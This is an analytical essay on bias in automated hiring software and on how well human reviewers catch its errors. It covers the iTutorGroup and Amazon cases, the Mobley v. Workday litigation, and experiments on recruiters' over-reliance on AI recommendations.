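This was a small, well-designed experiment. Pincus changed only the date of birth, so that was the obvious explanation for the different result. A single pair of applications cannot rule out every other explanation (the company might have needed more tutors the next day), but it was ample reason for an investigation. She also had two advantages that most applicants lack. The rejection was instant, which suggested that no person had read her application, and the job had only one stated requirement, which she met. An applicant who waits three weeks for a decision based on scores and several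 people's opinions cannot run nearly as clean a test, which is one of the difficulties in the litigation over Workday's hiring software.

An employer could run the same test on itself in minutes by submitting applications that differ only in the date of birth. But the test is useful only to an employer that does not know what its software is doing. If the allegations are true, somebody at iTutorGroup chose the age limits and the software applied them correctly, so checking whether the program followed its instructions would have found nothing wrong.

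For this reason the case is poor evidence about over-reliance on automation or about artificial intelligence, although Karasik and his colleagues call it the EEOC's first settlement over AI software bias and the agency itself linked the lawsuit to its initiative on AI. The law firm Seyfarth points out in *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the complaint alleged only that the system asked for dates of birth and rejected people above certain ages. The complaint did not mention AI or machine learning, and a recruiter could do the same by sorting a spreadsheet. Automation did make the alleged practice quicker and less visible, since no recruiter had to read a qualified woman's application and turn her down for her age.

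The remedy took much longer than the discovery. The agency first tried to settle privately, then sued in May 2022. The two sides planned to argue first about whether tutors were employees and then about the applicants the software had rejected, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. They settled before reaching the second stage. The companies denied all the allegations, and no court made findings about who wrote the rule, when it took effect or how long it ran.

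The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) covers rejections made in March and April 2020. A judge signed it in September 2023, almost three and a half years later. The companies agreed to pay $365,000, half as back pay and half as compensatory damages. Split equally among 200 people, that would be about $1,800 each. The companies may not ask applicants for a date of birth before making an offer, though they may ask whether someone is over 18.

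By then the companies had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so the decree could not give anyone a job. If any of the companies resumes hiring there, it must invite in writing the people it allegedly rejected because of their age to apply again, interview everyone who does, and explain to the EEOC why it turned down any of them. This remedy is unusually thoughtful because it offers another chance at a job as well as compensation for the lost one. But the companies may never resume hiring there, and people who were 60 in 2020 are unlikely to have waited for them to do so.

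### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon employees discovered the fault themselves. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported this in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), citing five unnamed people familiar with the project.

According to these sources, a team at Amazon began in 2014 to build programs that would rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. By 2015 the company realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

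The predominance of men in the data, to which Reuters attributed the bias, does not fully explain it. If the company had hired women and men at equal rates, the word "women's" should have been little help in predicting who would be hired, even with few women among past applicants. The article does not establish whether past decisions had favoured men, the program rated people by their resemblance to earlier applicants, or something else was wrong with the data.

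Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally. This was a weak repair, because a program that can no longer use one word may rely on others that correlate with it, and nobody can list them all in advance. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017, so it took about a year to find the fault and between one and two more to end the project. Gender bias may not have been the main reason for ending it, because the tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and its results were often close to random.

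The harm depends on whether recruiters used the ratings, and accounts differ on whether they did. The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. If recruiters only glanced at the experimental tool's recommendations, few applicants can have been harmed. If they searched for people near the top of its list, they may have overlooked women, and neither they nor the women would have had a way to notice.

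Reuters did not publish the programs, the training data or any test results, and it did not explain how employees found the pattern. The case is evidence that the people who build a tool can find such a fault before an employer depends on it. It is weaker evidence that AI discriminates in hiring, though it is often cited as proof of that. The developers could inspect and change a program, and they did not need to know how any rejected applicant would have performed, because penalizing the word "women's" is indefensible regardless.

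### What employers say about their own filters

Three cases are too few to show how often filters reject good applicants. The best-known survey on the question is *Hidden Workers* (2021), by Joseph Fuller and colleagues at Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. It covered more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Of these employers, 88% agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because the candidates did not match the exact criteria in the job description. For jobs that need some training but not a degree, the figure was 94%. About half of the companies filtered out people with an employment gap of more than six months.

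The first figure, 88%, is the share of employers who thought that their filters rejected any qualified applicants at all. People sometimes misquote it as the share of qualified applicants rejected. An employer that believed it had wrongly rejected three people in ten years could truthfully have agreed. The executives also faced the missing-feedback problem. They may have heard of a good candidate whom the software turned down, or inferred the problem from vacancies they could not fill, but few can have counted the qualified applicants they lost.

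The survey also predates the recent spread of generative AI in recruitment, so it only covers older filters. The Australian surveys are newer, but the Commissioner's counted the agencies that used automated tools, and the union's recorded how people felt about the tools. Neither measured how many good applicants the tools had rejected, and a survey of employers cannot measure that unless the employers have first assessed some of the people they turned away.

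*Hidden Workers* does show that most employers already suspected their filters of rejecting qualified people and kept using them. That is a rational choice for a company with plenty of good applicants, since it saves recruiters' time and bears almost none of the harm from a wrong rejection. Better information alone may not change its behaviour. Employers that cannot fill their vacancies have the most to gain from checking, and they could start by reading a few dozen applications their software has rejected.

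## Mobley v. Workday: reconstructing who or what rejected an applicant

Wendy Pincus exposed iTutorGroup's alleged age rule by changing one date on her application, but Derek Mobley had no such simple test. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, claiming that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of their race, age or disability. Workday denies this, and no court has found that its software discriminates. The two sides still disagree over whether the software scored most of the people who have joined the case.

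### More than 100 rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so a person or a program could infer his race and rough age. Many of the jobs required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he alleges that people with depression are likely to do worse on these.

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises Mobley's complaint, in which he says he met the requirements of the jobs he applied for. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already working on contract in a role that allegedly required the same qualifications. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

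The Unum email is good evidence that a machine made that decision, although a recruiter on a late shift could also have made it. It is much weaker evidence that Workday's artificial intelligence was involved, because the software could have sent the same email at any hour by applying a yes-or-no rule set by Unum, such as a minimum number of years in customer service.

The significance of the number of rejections depends on how likely each one was. If each application had a 3% chance of leading to a job, and the results were independent, about one person in 21 would get no job from 100 applications. But Mobley says he was rejected at the screening stage. If a qualified applicant had a 10% chance of passing that stage each time, only about one in 38,000 would fail 100 times in a row. His results were probably not independent, however, since he presumably sent much the same résumé each time.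 A hundred recruiters who disliked the same thing about it would all reject him, just as one program would if it marked him down for that thing every time.

Mobley's case could proceed without his ruling out these explanations, because at this stage a judge assumes that the facts in a complaint are true and asks only whether the claim is plausible. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Judge Rita Lin found the claim plausible, given the number and timing of the rejections and the allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) pointed out that Mobley had not yet had a chance to find out what part, if any, the software had played.

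### The rulings from 2024 to 2026

Workday argued that discrimination law did not apply to it because it sold software and did not hire anyone for its customers. Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let most of a revised version proceed that July. The federal statutes define an employer to include its agents, and she held that a vendor may be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, and also the claim that it was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers.

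The main remaining claim was disparate impact, which means that a practice applied to everyone puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whether or not anybody intended it. A plaintiff must identify the practice and show both the disparity and that the practice caused it.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool removes everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor knows this but the employers do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that, unless the vendor could be liable as an agent, it seemed nobody would be. Her example shows a real weakness in relying on recruiters to supervise such tools, since they cannot object to a rule they have never seen.

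In May 2025 Lin granted preliminary certification of the age claim. This means that she decided early in the case, on a low standard of proof, that people's claims look similar enough for the court to notify them of the lawsuit and let them join it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To meet that last condition, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person's application and produced a result short of a recommendation to hire, and that result must have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

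Lin excluded anyone whom the software had screened only on criteria the employer chose. In that case, she reasoned, Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet. An applicant with a rejection like the one from Unum could therefore be included or excluded, depending on what happened in those 55 minutes.

She did not require members to show that they were qualified, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. That is enough for someone who wants the court to stop a practice, though a person seeking damages may have to prove more. Workday objected that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the period and that hundreds of millions of people might join. (Its wording leaves open who or what rejected them, which is what the case is about.)

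On 6 March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She dismissed some claims under California law but let the plaintiffs amend them. She also dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, because the complaint did not allege that the screening tools could detect those conditions. The employment-law writer Heather Bussing thought the order changed little, as she wrote in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

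The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran its tools from its California headquarters. In June Lin let the California claims proceed on that basis, even for people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, according to lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the March ruling on age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these orders decided whether the software had put anyone at a disadvantage.

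### Three features and their switches

The dispute now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and an applicant's materials and compares them. It reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or as "pending" or "unable to score". Spotlight measures how well an application fits the employer's specification for the job. Fetch searches a company's records of past applicants for people who might suit a current vacancy.

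Each customer decides whether to switch a feature on and how to configure it. Workday says most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match, and that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data. Spotlight belongs to HiredScore, which Workday acquired in April 2024, more than a year after Mobley sued. Workday called HiredScore "a separate product" and wanted the case to exclude people who applied to its users, but Lin included them in July 2025, PPC Land reports.

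The features could harm an applicant in different ways. A low match on Candidate Skills Match or Spotlight might lead a recruiter to reject an application or never open it. A person whom Fetch passes over receives no rejection, because she has not applied for the new job and does not know that the company was looking. She is therefore unlikely to suspect the software and, unlike Mobley, has no rejections to count.

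### The plaintiffs' motion

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. They argued that the case was too expensive and complex for applicants to pursue one by one (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). This is hard to dispute, because an applicant who lost one chance at a modestly paid job could not sensibly pay an expert to analyse a vendor's software.

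The plaintiffs mainly argue that Workday applied a common screening design across its customers, using historical hiring data, according to a later episode of Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. If so, a court could decide once whether that design disadvantages a group, without examining each recruiter's choices. The plaintiffs cite expert analyses of rejections and the grades applicants received. The disparity in rejections allegedly exceeded 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and 15 for women, and was larger still for Black women. They also point to many quick rejections at night and at weekends.

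Eighteen standard deviations practically rules out chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the disparity. For two groups of n people each, with rejection rates p₁ and p₂ that average p, the number of standard deviations is

(p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose employers reject 97.6% of one group and 97% of another. The difference is more than 18 standard deviations with 500,000 people in each group, but less than two with 5,000 in each. The disparity is the same in both cases, and it is not trivial, because the first group's pass rate is a fifth lower (2.4% against 3%).

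The figure also does not establish the cause. A difference in rejections could come from the software, recruiters, employers' own rules or differences in the jobs people applied for. A difference in the grades would be more useful evidence against Workday, because the software assigns them before a recruiter can act. The people compared would still need to have similar qualifications and to have applied for similar jobs.

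### Workday's answer

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the proposed classes and, in a separate filing, asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Each of them would then have to sue alone. According to a Reuters report, translated by Boursorama as *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, Workday's central argument is that the plaintiffs have not shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers, so no common evidence could answer that question for everyone.

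Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings in more detail. Workday says "there is no evidence" that any of its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. If the employers they applied to never switched a feature on, those people do not belong in the collective. But a lack of evidence might also mean that nobody has retrieved the scores. In 2025 Workday told Lin that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match result. It is unclear how many of the 15,000 have been checked this way.

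Workday also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The declarations don't come from a random sample of applicants, which weakens this argument. Nearly everyone who joins a lawsuit about rejections has been rejected, so their experiences will look alike whatever the software does. Even a large effect would be hard for one person to notice. If a feature raised the rejection rate from 97% to 98.5%, it would halve an applicant's chance of getting through, but someone who applied for 20 jobs would most likely be rejected by all of them either way.

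If the same figures are typical, about 18% of the relevant employers had one of the features enabled, and somebody who applied to ten employers chosen at random would have had about an 87% chance of reaching at least one that did. The true chance could be lower, because an employer may have enabled the feature only for some jobs or only after the person applied. This estimate does not prove that any particular member received a score, but it is a reason to look up the scores before concluding that most members never had one.

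The lack of ages is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. Workday says the data obtained in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, contains no ages. The plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age, and also declined to give an opinion on causation. Without ages, the plaintiffs cannot directly show that older applicants did worse, which is the first thing they need to show.

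Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years or work histories could stand in for age. Someone who finished college in 1995 is usually in their fifties today, but people who graduated late or left the year off their résumé would make the comparison less accurate. Such errors usually make a real difference look smaller, so an estimate based on graduation years could still be informative if the plaintiffs can get those years for enough applicants.

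Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. A decision for Workday would mean that the claims were too different to try together, not that its software is fair. If the plaintiffs win, they will still have to prove that the software discriminates.

### Do customers keep full control?

A Workday spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said that the company's AI tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Employers do have formal control, since they can switch the features off or leave them on and ignore the results. Workday also says its AI cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer.

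The extent of the participation is less clear. Workday promised on its website, as quoted in Lin's 2024 order, to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". ("Dispositioning" an application means recording its outcome, often a rejection.) Both statements could be true if an employer sets a rule once and the software applies it to thousands of people. The employer would then have participated without any recruiter considering those applicants.

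Even when a recruiter makes every rejection herself, a score may have decided most of them. Suppose she has 600 applications and each takes two minutes to read. Reading them all would take 20 hours, so she reads the 60 with the best scores, picks her interviewees and rejects the other 540 with one click. The system records her as the person who rejected them. She had the authority to read further, but she knew only where those 540 applicants ranked, so her decision to reject them fell well short of meaningful human review.

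There is little evidence on how often recruiters work this way. Neither the reports about Amazon's tool nor the Harvard and Accenture survey covers Workday's features. Experiments on how far reviewers follow a recommendation are a better guide to how recruiters use a score.

Workday's statement is therefore a fair description of who has authority, but it does not establish that recruiters use that authority. The uncertainty also creates difficulties for the plaintiffs, because one employer may ignore the "low" label while another never opens an application that carries it. In 2025 Lin thought this variation did not matter for preliminary certification, because an unfair recommendation would put applicants on an unequal footing however much weight each employer gave it. She can examine the evidence more critically when she decides whether to keep the collective together.

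### What a record would need to contain

A good audit log could settle much of this argument in minutes. The log for an application sent at 12:55 a.m. and rejected at 1:50 might contain the following.

| What happened | What the log would contain | Would it fit the age collective? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own rule rejected the applicant | The rule, the answer that triggered it and an automatic rejection, with no AI score | No |
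| Software rejected the applicant because of an AI score | The score, the version of the model and an automatic rejection linked to the score | Yes |
| A recruiter saw a low score and rejected the applicant | The score, the time it appeared on her screen and a rejection from her account | Yes, though she might have decided the same without it |
| A recruiter rejected the applicant without a score | The feature switched off or no score produced, and a rejection from her account | No |

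The log must record whether a feature was on for that job at that time, since an employer's current settings are weak evidence of how an application was handled in 2021. It should also distinguish a score that the software sent to the employer from one that a recruiter saw. Under Lin's definition, a sent score is enough for someone to join the collective, but a score that nobody saw cannot have influenced a recruiter unless it changed the order of her list.

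Besides the name of the recruiter who issued the final rejection, the log should record whether she opened the application, how long she had it open, and how many other applicants she rejected with the same click. Opening a file doesn't prove that she read it carefully, but a recruiter who rejected 540 people in one action without opening any of their files cannot have judged them individually.

Testing for age discrimination would also require the applicants' ages, stored where recruiters and the scoring software cannot see them. If Workday had kept the old version of the model and its inputs, an expert could change only the graduation year on a résumé, from 1995 to 2015, and run it again. This would be Pincus's experiment with direct access to the model, and it could be repeated on thousands of applications. The test could miss discrimination through other clues to age, such as a long career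 or an old programming language, so the expert would also have to compare the scores of older and younger people with similar qualifications.

A log can show how much scores influence recruiters in general, but even a complete one cannot show what a particular recruiter would have done without the score. If the software calculates a number before it assigns a label, applicants just above the line between "good" and "fair" should, as a group, be nearly identical to those just below it. If recruiters open 60% of the applications just above the line and 15% of those just below it, the label must account for most of the difference.

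## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

Employers lack feedback on the applicants they reject. Experimenters can get around this by using tasks with known answers, or by controlling the advice and giving it to only some reviewers. Several teams have done this with hiring decisions, and one has let people run trading algorithms in a laboratory market. The results are mixed, although they are often summarized as showing that people do whatever the machine recommends.

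### Following good advice and following bad

Any such experiment should measure separately how often reviewers follow the system's advice when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. A good reviewer usually follows correct advice and rarely follows incorrect advice. An overall agreement rate combines the two measures and can completely hide over-reliance.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations about whether to interview an applicant, and 90 of them are right. Anna accepts 85 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 75 of the right ones and all 10 wrong ones. Both agree with the system 85% of the time, but Anna makes 95 correct decisions and Ben makes 75.

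If each decision is a simple yes or no, the reviewer's accuracy supplies the missing information. Let a be the share of advice that is right, F the share that the reviewer follows, and A the share of her decisions that are correct. The rate at which she follows wrong advice is then

w = ½ × [1 − (A − F)/(1 − a)].

For Anna, A − F is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10, so w is 0. For Ben it is 0.75 − 0.85 = −0.10, so w is 1.

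An experiment should also include a comparison group that gets no advice, because a reviewer who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake on her own.

### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

Dell'Acqua came close to measuring both rates in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to screen applicants for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew each person's score. The recruiters had to judge only whether an applicant's maths ability was above a threshold, based on details such as education. They charged $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

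Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. He told them how accurate their AI was. Each recruiter judged 44 applications. After each of the first 12, they learned whether they had been correct. They judged four of those without AI and eight with it. The results come from the other 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

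| AI's accuracy | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Nearly 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua mainly claims that recruiters did worse with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, but the evidence for this is thin. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). He also scored each decision from 1 to 10 by combining it with the recruiter's stated confidence. The average score was about 7.2 with the better AI and 7.4 with the worse one, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The difference in time is much more convincing. Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application, though it is unclear whether they clicked on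 more of the information.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the recruiters with the better AI, if anything, rejected its advice too often. If they had accepted all of it, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. They did slightly better than recruiters with no AI, though not significantly so. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which claims instead that they made worse decisions.

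The paper does not report separately how often recruiters followed right and wrong advice, but the formula gives an estimate. With the 85% AI, recruiters followed about 78% of the right advice and 48% of the wrong advice. With the 75% AI, they followed about 69% of the right advice and only 5% of the wrong advice. The formula passes one test, since recruiters with an AI that is almost never wrong should be correct as often as they follow its advice, and both figures are 85%.

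Taken at face value, this supports Dell'Acqua better than his own comparison of accuracy does. Recruiters accepted 48% of the better AI's mistakes and only 5% of the weaker one's. But 5% is suspiciously low. Recruiters without AI were wrong 28% of the time, and the instructions said that the AI's mistakes were on close calls, where people should do worse than usual. Perhaps the weaker AI's mistakes were more obvious than the instructions suggested, or there is a problem with how the paper measured whether that group followed the AI. The 48% also overstates over-reliance, since the recruiters would have got some of those close calls wrong without help. To settle this, we would need to know how the recruiters without AI did on the same applications.

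Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which checking takes effort. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking an application properly always produces one but takes effort equivalent to 0.2. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, following its advice is worth 0.75 on average and checking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so she checks everything and makes no mistakes. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, following is worth 0.85, so she stops checking and 15% of her decisions are wrong. This is sensible for her, but her employer gets worse decisions with the better AI.

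The weak point is the assumption that checking always works. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic and argues that the basic tension would remain without it. But his recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, less often than the weaker AI. Checking is then worthwhile only if the recruiter can see something in the application that the AI has missed.

He also reports that the benefit of the weaker AI came mostly from more experienced recruiters. It raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 points for less experienced ones. The uncertainty in that comparison is about as large as the difference, so it is too early for employers to assume that senior staff make better reviewers.

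Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. He points out that the descriptions of the two AIs also differed in wording, with one said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other to have performed "well" and made "some". If the wording made recruiters less careful, an employer could fix the problem by describing its software more soberly, without reducing the software's quality.

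### Biased advice about equal candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers would correct an AI's racial bias. They recruited 575 people in the United States from the online panel Prolific and had usable data from 528. Most were not professional recruiters. The researchers paid participants $8.65 each for about 25 minutes.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and to choose three people to interview. All five candidates were men. Four had work histories that an earlier group of raters had found about equally good, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Of the four, two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers signalled race through names and memberships of student and ethnic associations. Half of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were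 low-status, such as housekeeper.

Everyone did the first round without advice. In the other three rounds, which came in random order, a simulated AI gave balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided recommendations. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés, and reversed its direction for some participants. Participants had to choose three people and nearly always passed over the unqualified one, so either the white or the non-white candidates got two places and the other group got one. The table shows the estimated chance that the white candidates got two places.

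| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The effect is very large. Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between the participants' preferences and the AI's when the bias was moderate, and participants resisted only slightly when it was extreme. The 90% figure means that each white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white candidate about 55%, not that white candidates got 90% of the places. Without advice, each of the four candidates had about a 75% chance.

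An important limit of the design is that the four candidates were equally good. Any three were a reasonable choice, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the selection. Someone with about a minute for each résumé might sensibly use the advice to break a tie. The two rates cannot be calculated because the bias was in the pattern of recommendations, and no single recommendation was wrong. The experiment is strong evidence that reviewers do not remove a bias when they have no other reason to prefer one candidate, but it did not test whether they would reject a clearly better candidate because the AI had.

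The fifth candidate was no help with that question either, because the AI never recommended him. Participants still chose him in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%. The team dropped those rounds as failures of attention. That is reasonable for measuring the AI's influence, but an employer would also want to know about careless reviewing. The team discarded another 429 rounds because of an error in the recommendations shown, which left 1,526.

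In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the study's lead author, Kyra Wilson, said that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". The table does not support this very well, since participants closely followed one-sided recommendations, which are the most obvious kind. Her remark better fits the participants who called the recommendations unimportant. They shifted by only 4 percentage points on average when a one-sided AI followed common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against those stereotypes. They may have been on guard only against the bias they expected. This finding was exploratory and based on what participants said after they had finished.

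Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people "cannot adequately identify and mitigate" such biases. It would be safer to say that the participants did not, because the researchers had told them only that the study was about whether the AI's recommendations resembled people's and made decisions more efficient, which gave them no reason to look for discrimination.

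### Professionals in Italy and Germany

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger experiment on professionals, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, as a case study of human oversight in lending and hiring. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair.

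Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Participants did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The equal rates don't show that they followed right and wrong advice equally often, because a discriminatory system can still recommend the better candidate most of the time. The 55% rate is also only slightly above the 50% expected from someone who chose between two people by tossing a coin.

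The professionals seem to have followed the AI much less closely than the American participants did. One possible reason is that the professionals had their own preferences to act on. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people's choices reflected their preferences about as much with an AI as without one. If reviewers do act on their own preferences, they can let the system's discrimination through and add their own. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

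Doubting an AI system does little to stop reviewers from following it, so what they say about it is a bad guide to how they will use it. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which experienced recruiters who said they doubted AI still tended to accept its inconsistent recommendations. The Americans who rated the AI's advice as poor were also about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white ones.

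Language models also write summaries and interview questions, where a mistake may be an omission. In HIIG's *Who hired this bot*, a recruiting manager describes preparing for an interview with an AI-generated guide that seemed excellent. The manager almost forgot to ask what the candidate wanted from a new employer because the guide did not include the question. This is a single anecdote, but an experiment that counts accepted and rejected recommendations would miss this kind of mistake. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) examines how recruiters who use generative AI perceive and misperceive their control over the work.

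### Traders who could stop their own robots

In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues let participants control the trading algorithms, whereas in most laboratory studies of algorithmic trading the experimenters control them. The participants were 137 students in Melbourne, who took part in 17 sessions.

Participants traded one type of share over 15 short periods. Each share paid a random dividend that averaged 50 cents a period, so it was worth $7.50 at the start and 50 cents less after each payment. Everyone could work this out, yet bubbles regularly form in markets of this kind. Four sessions allowed only manual trading. In the other 13, participants could also launch simple robots, which either kept an order in the market at a chosen price or waited to accept another trader's offer. In seven of these sessions, participants could stop a robot at any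 time. In three, they could not stop it until the period ended, and in the last three, they also paid a penalty if they failed to launch one in time. In all 13 sessions, they could still trade by hand while a robot was running.

Robots did not reliably bring prices closer to the share's true value, although the researchers had expected them to because people who use a robot have to plan ahead. The average gap between price and value was $1.79 with manual trading, $1.72 with robots that people could stop, $2.09 with robots they could not stop, and $1.61 with compulsory ones. None of these differences was significant, but with only three sessions in two of the groups, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

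Students used the stop button freely. Where they could stop robots, they launched about 11 a period and halted nine. In one session they started 35 in the first period, although no more than five ran at once. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, left a faulty router connected for about 40 minutes. The difference is easy to explain, because a student who stopped a robot lost nothing and needed nobody's permission.

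Stopping and replacing robots did not calm the market. Prices jumped around in the early periods, which Asparouhova and colleagues attribute to traders still guessing at one another's strategies. Sudden jumps were significantly more common than in manual trading only when traders had to use robots. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was wider with robots than in manual trading until about the tenth period.

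Trades that involved a manual order had about 65% lower odds of being part of a sudden fall. People may have steadied the market, or they may have traded by hand at calmer moments. Robot users earned no more than others on average. Those who combined robots with manual trading did earn more, but better traders may have been more likely to do both.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about oversight is that the robots never malfunctioned. Each participant had chosen the robot's price and could see its orders, so a bad result meant a bad strategy. The experiment is useful evidence that people will stop an algorithm when doing so is easy and they lose little by it, but it does not measure how quickly they notice a fault, work out its cause or stop the damage.

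### Do the remedies work?

Experiments have had mixed results on whether explaining why a system reached its answer helps reviewers spot its mistakes. In their survey of earlier work, Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation. They also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found explanations more valuable on difficult tasks. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after receiving an explanation of the algorithm and using it repeatedly. An explanation can also make bad advice more persuasive, and it takes time to read. Employers should test whether an explanation helps reviewers catch known mistakes before relying on it.

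Reviewers could instead decide before they see the advice. In the experiments by Dell'Acqua and by Wilson and colleagues, participants judged some applications without AI, but never the same application before and after seeing its recommendation. The method is promising because a reviewer who has already written "interview" has to change her mind to follow a wrong rejection. Researchers could also measure directly how often right and wrong recommendations made her switch. But if she has to read every application first, the software no longer saves her much time, so the method suits a sample of applications better than all of them.

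Feedback on accuracy looks disappointing in Dell'Acqua's experiment, where recruiters with the 85% AI still accepted an estimated 48% of its mistakes after a practice round. But every group got the feedback, so he could not test whether it helped. The practice was also very short. Over eight applications, an AI that is right 85% of the time makes 1.2 mistakes on average. If its mistakes fall at random, the chance of seeing none at all is

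0.85⁸ ≈ 27%.

More than a quarter of these recruiters may have finished practising without seeing their AI make a mistake. For the 75% accurate AI, the chance of seeing no mistakes is 10%.

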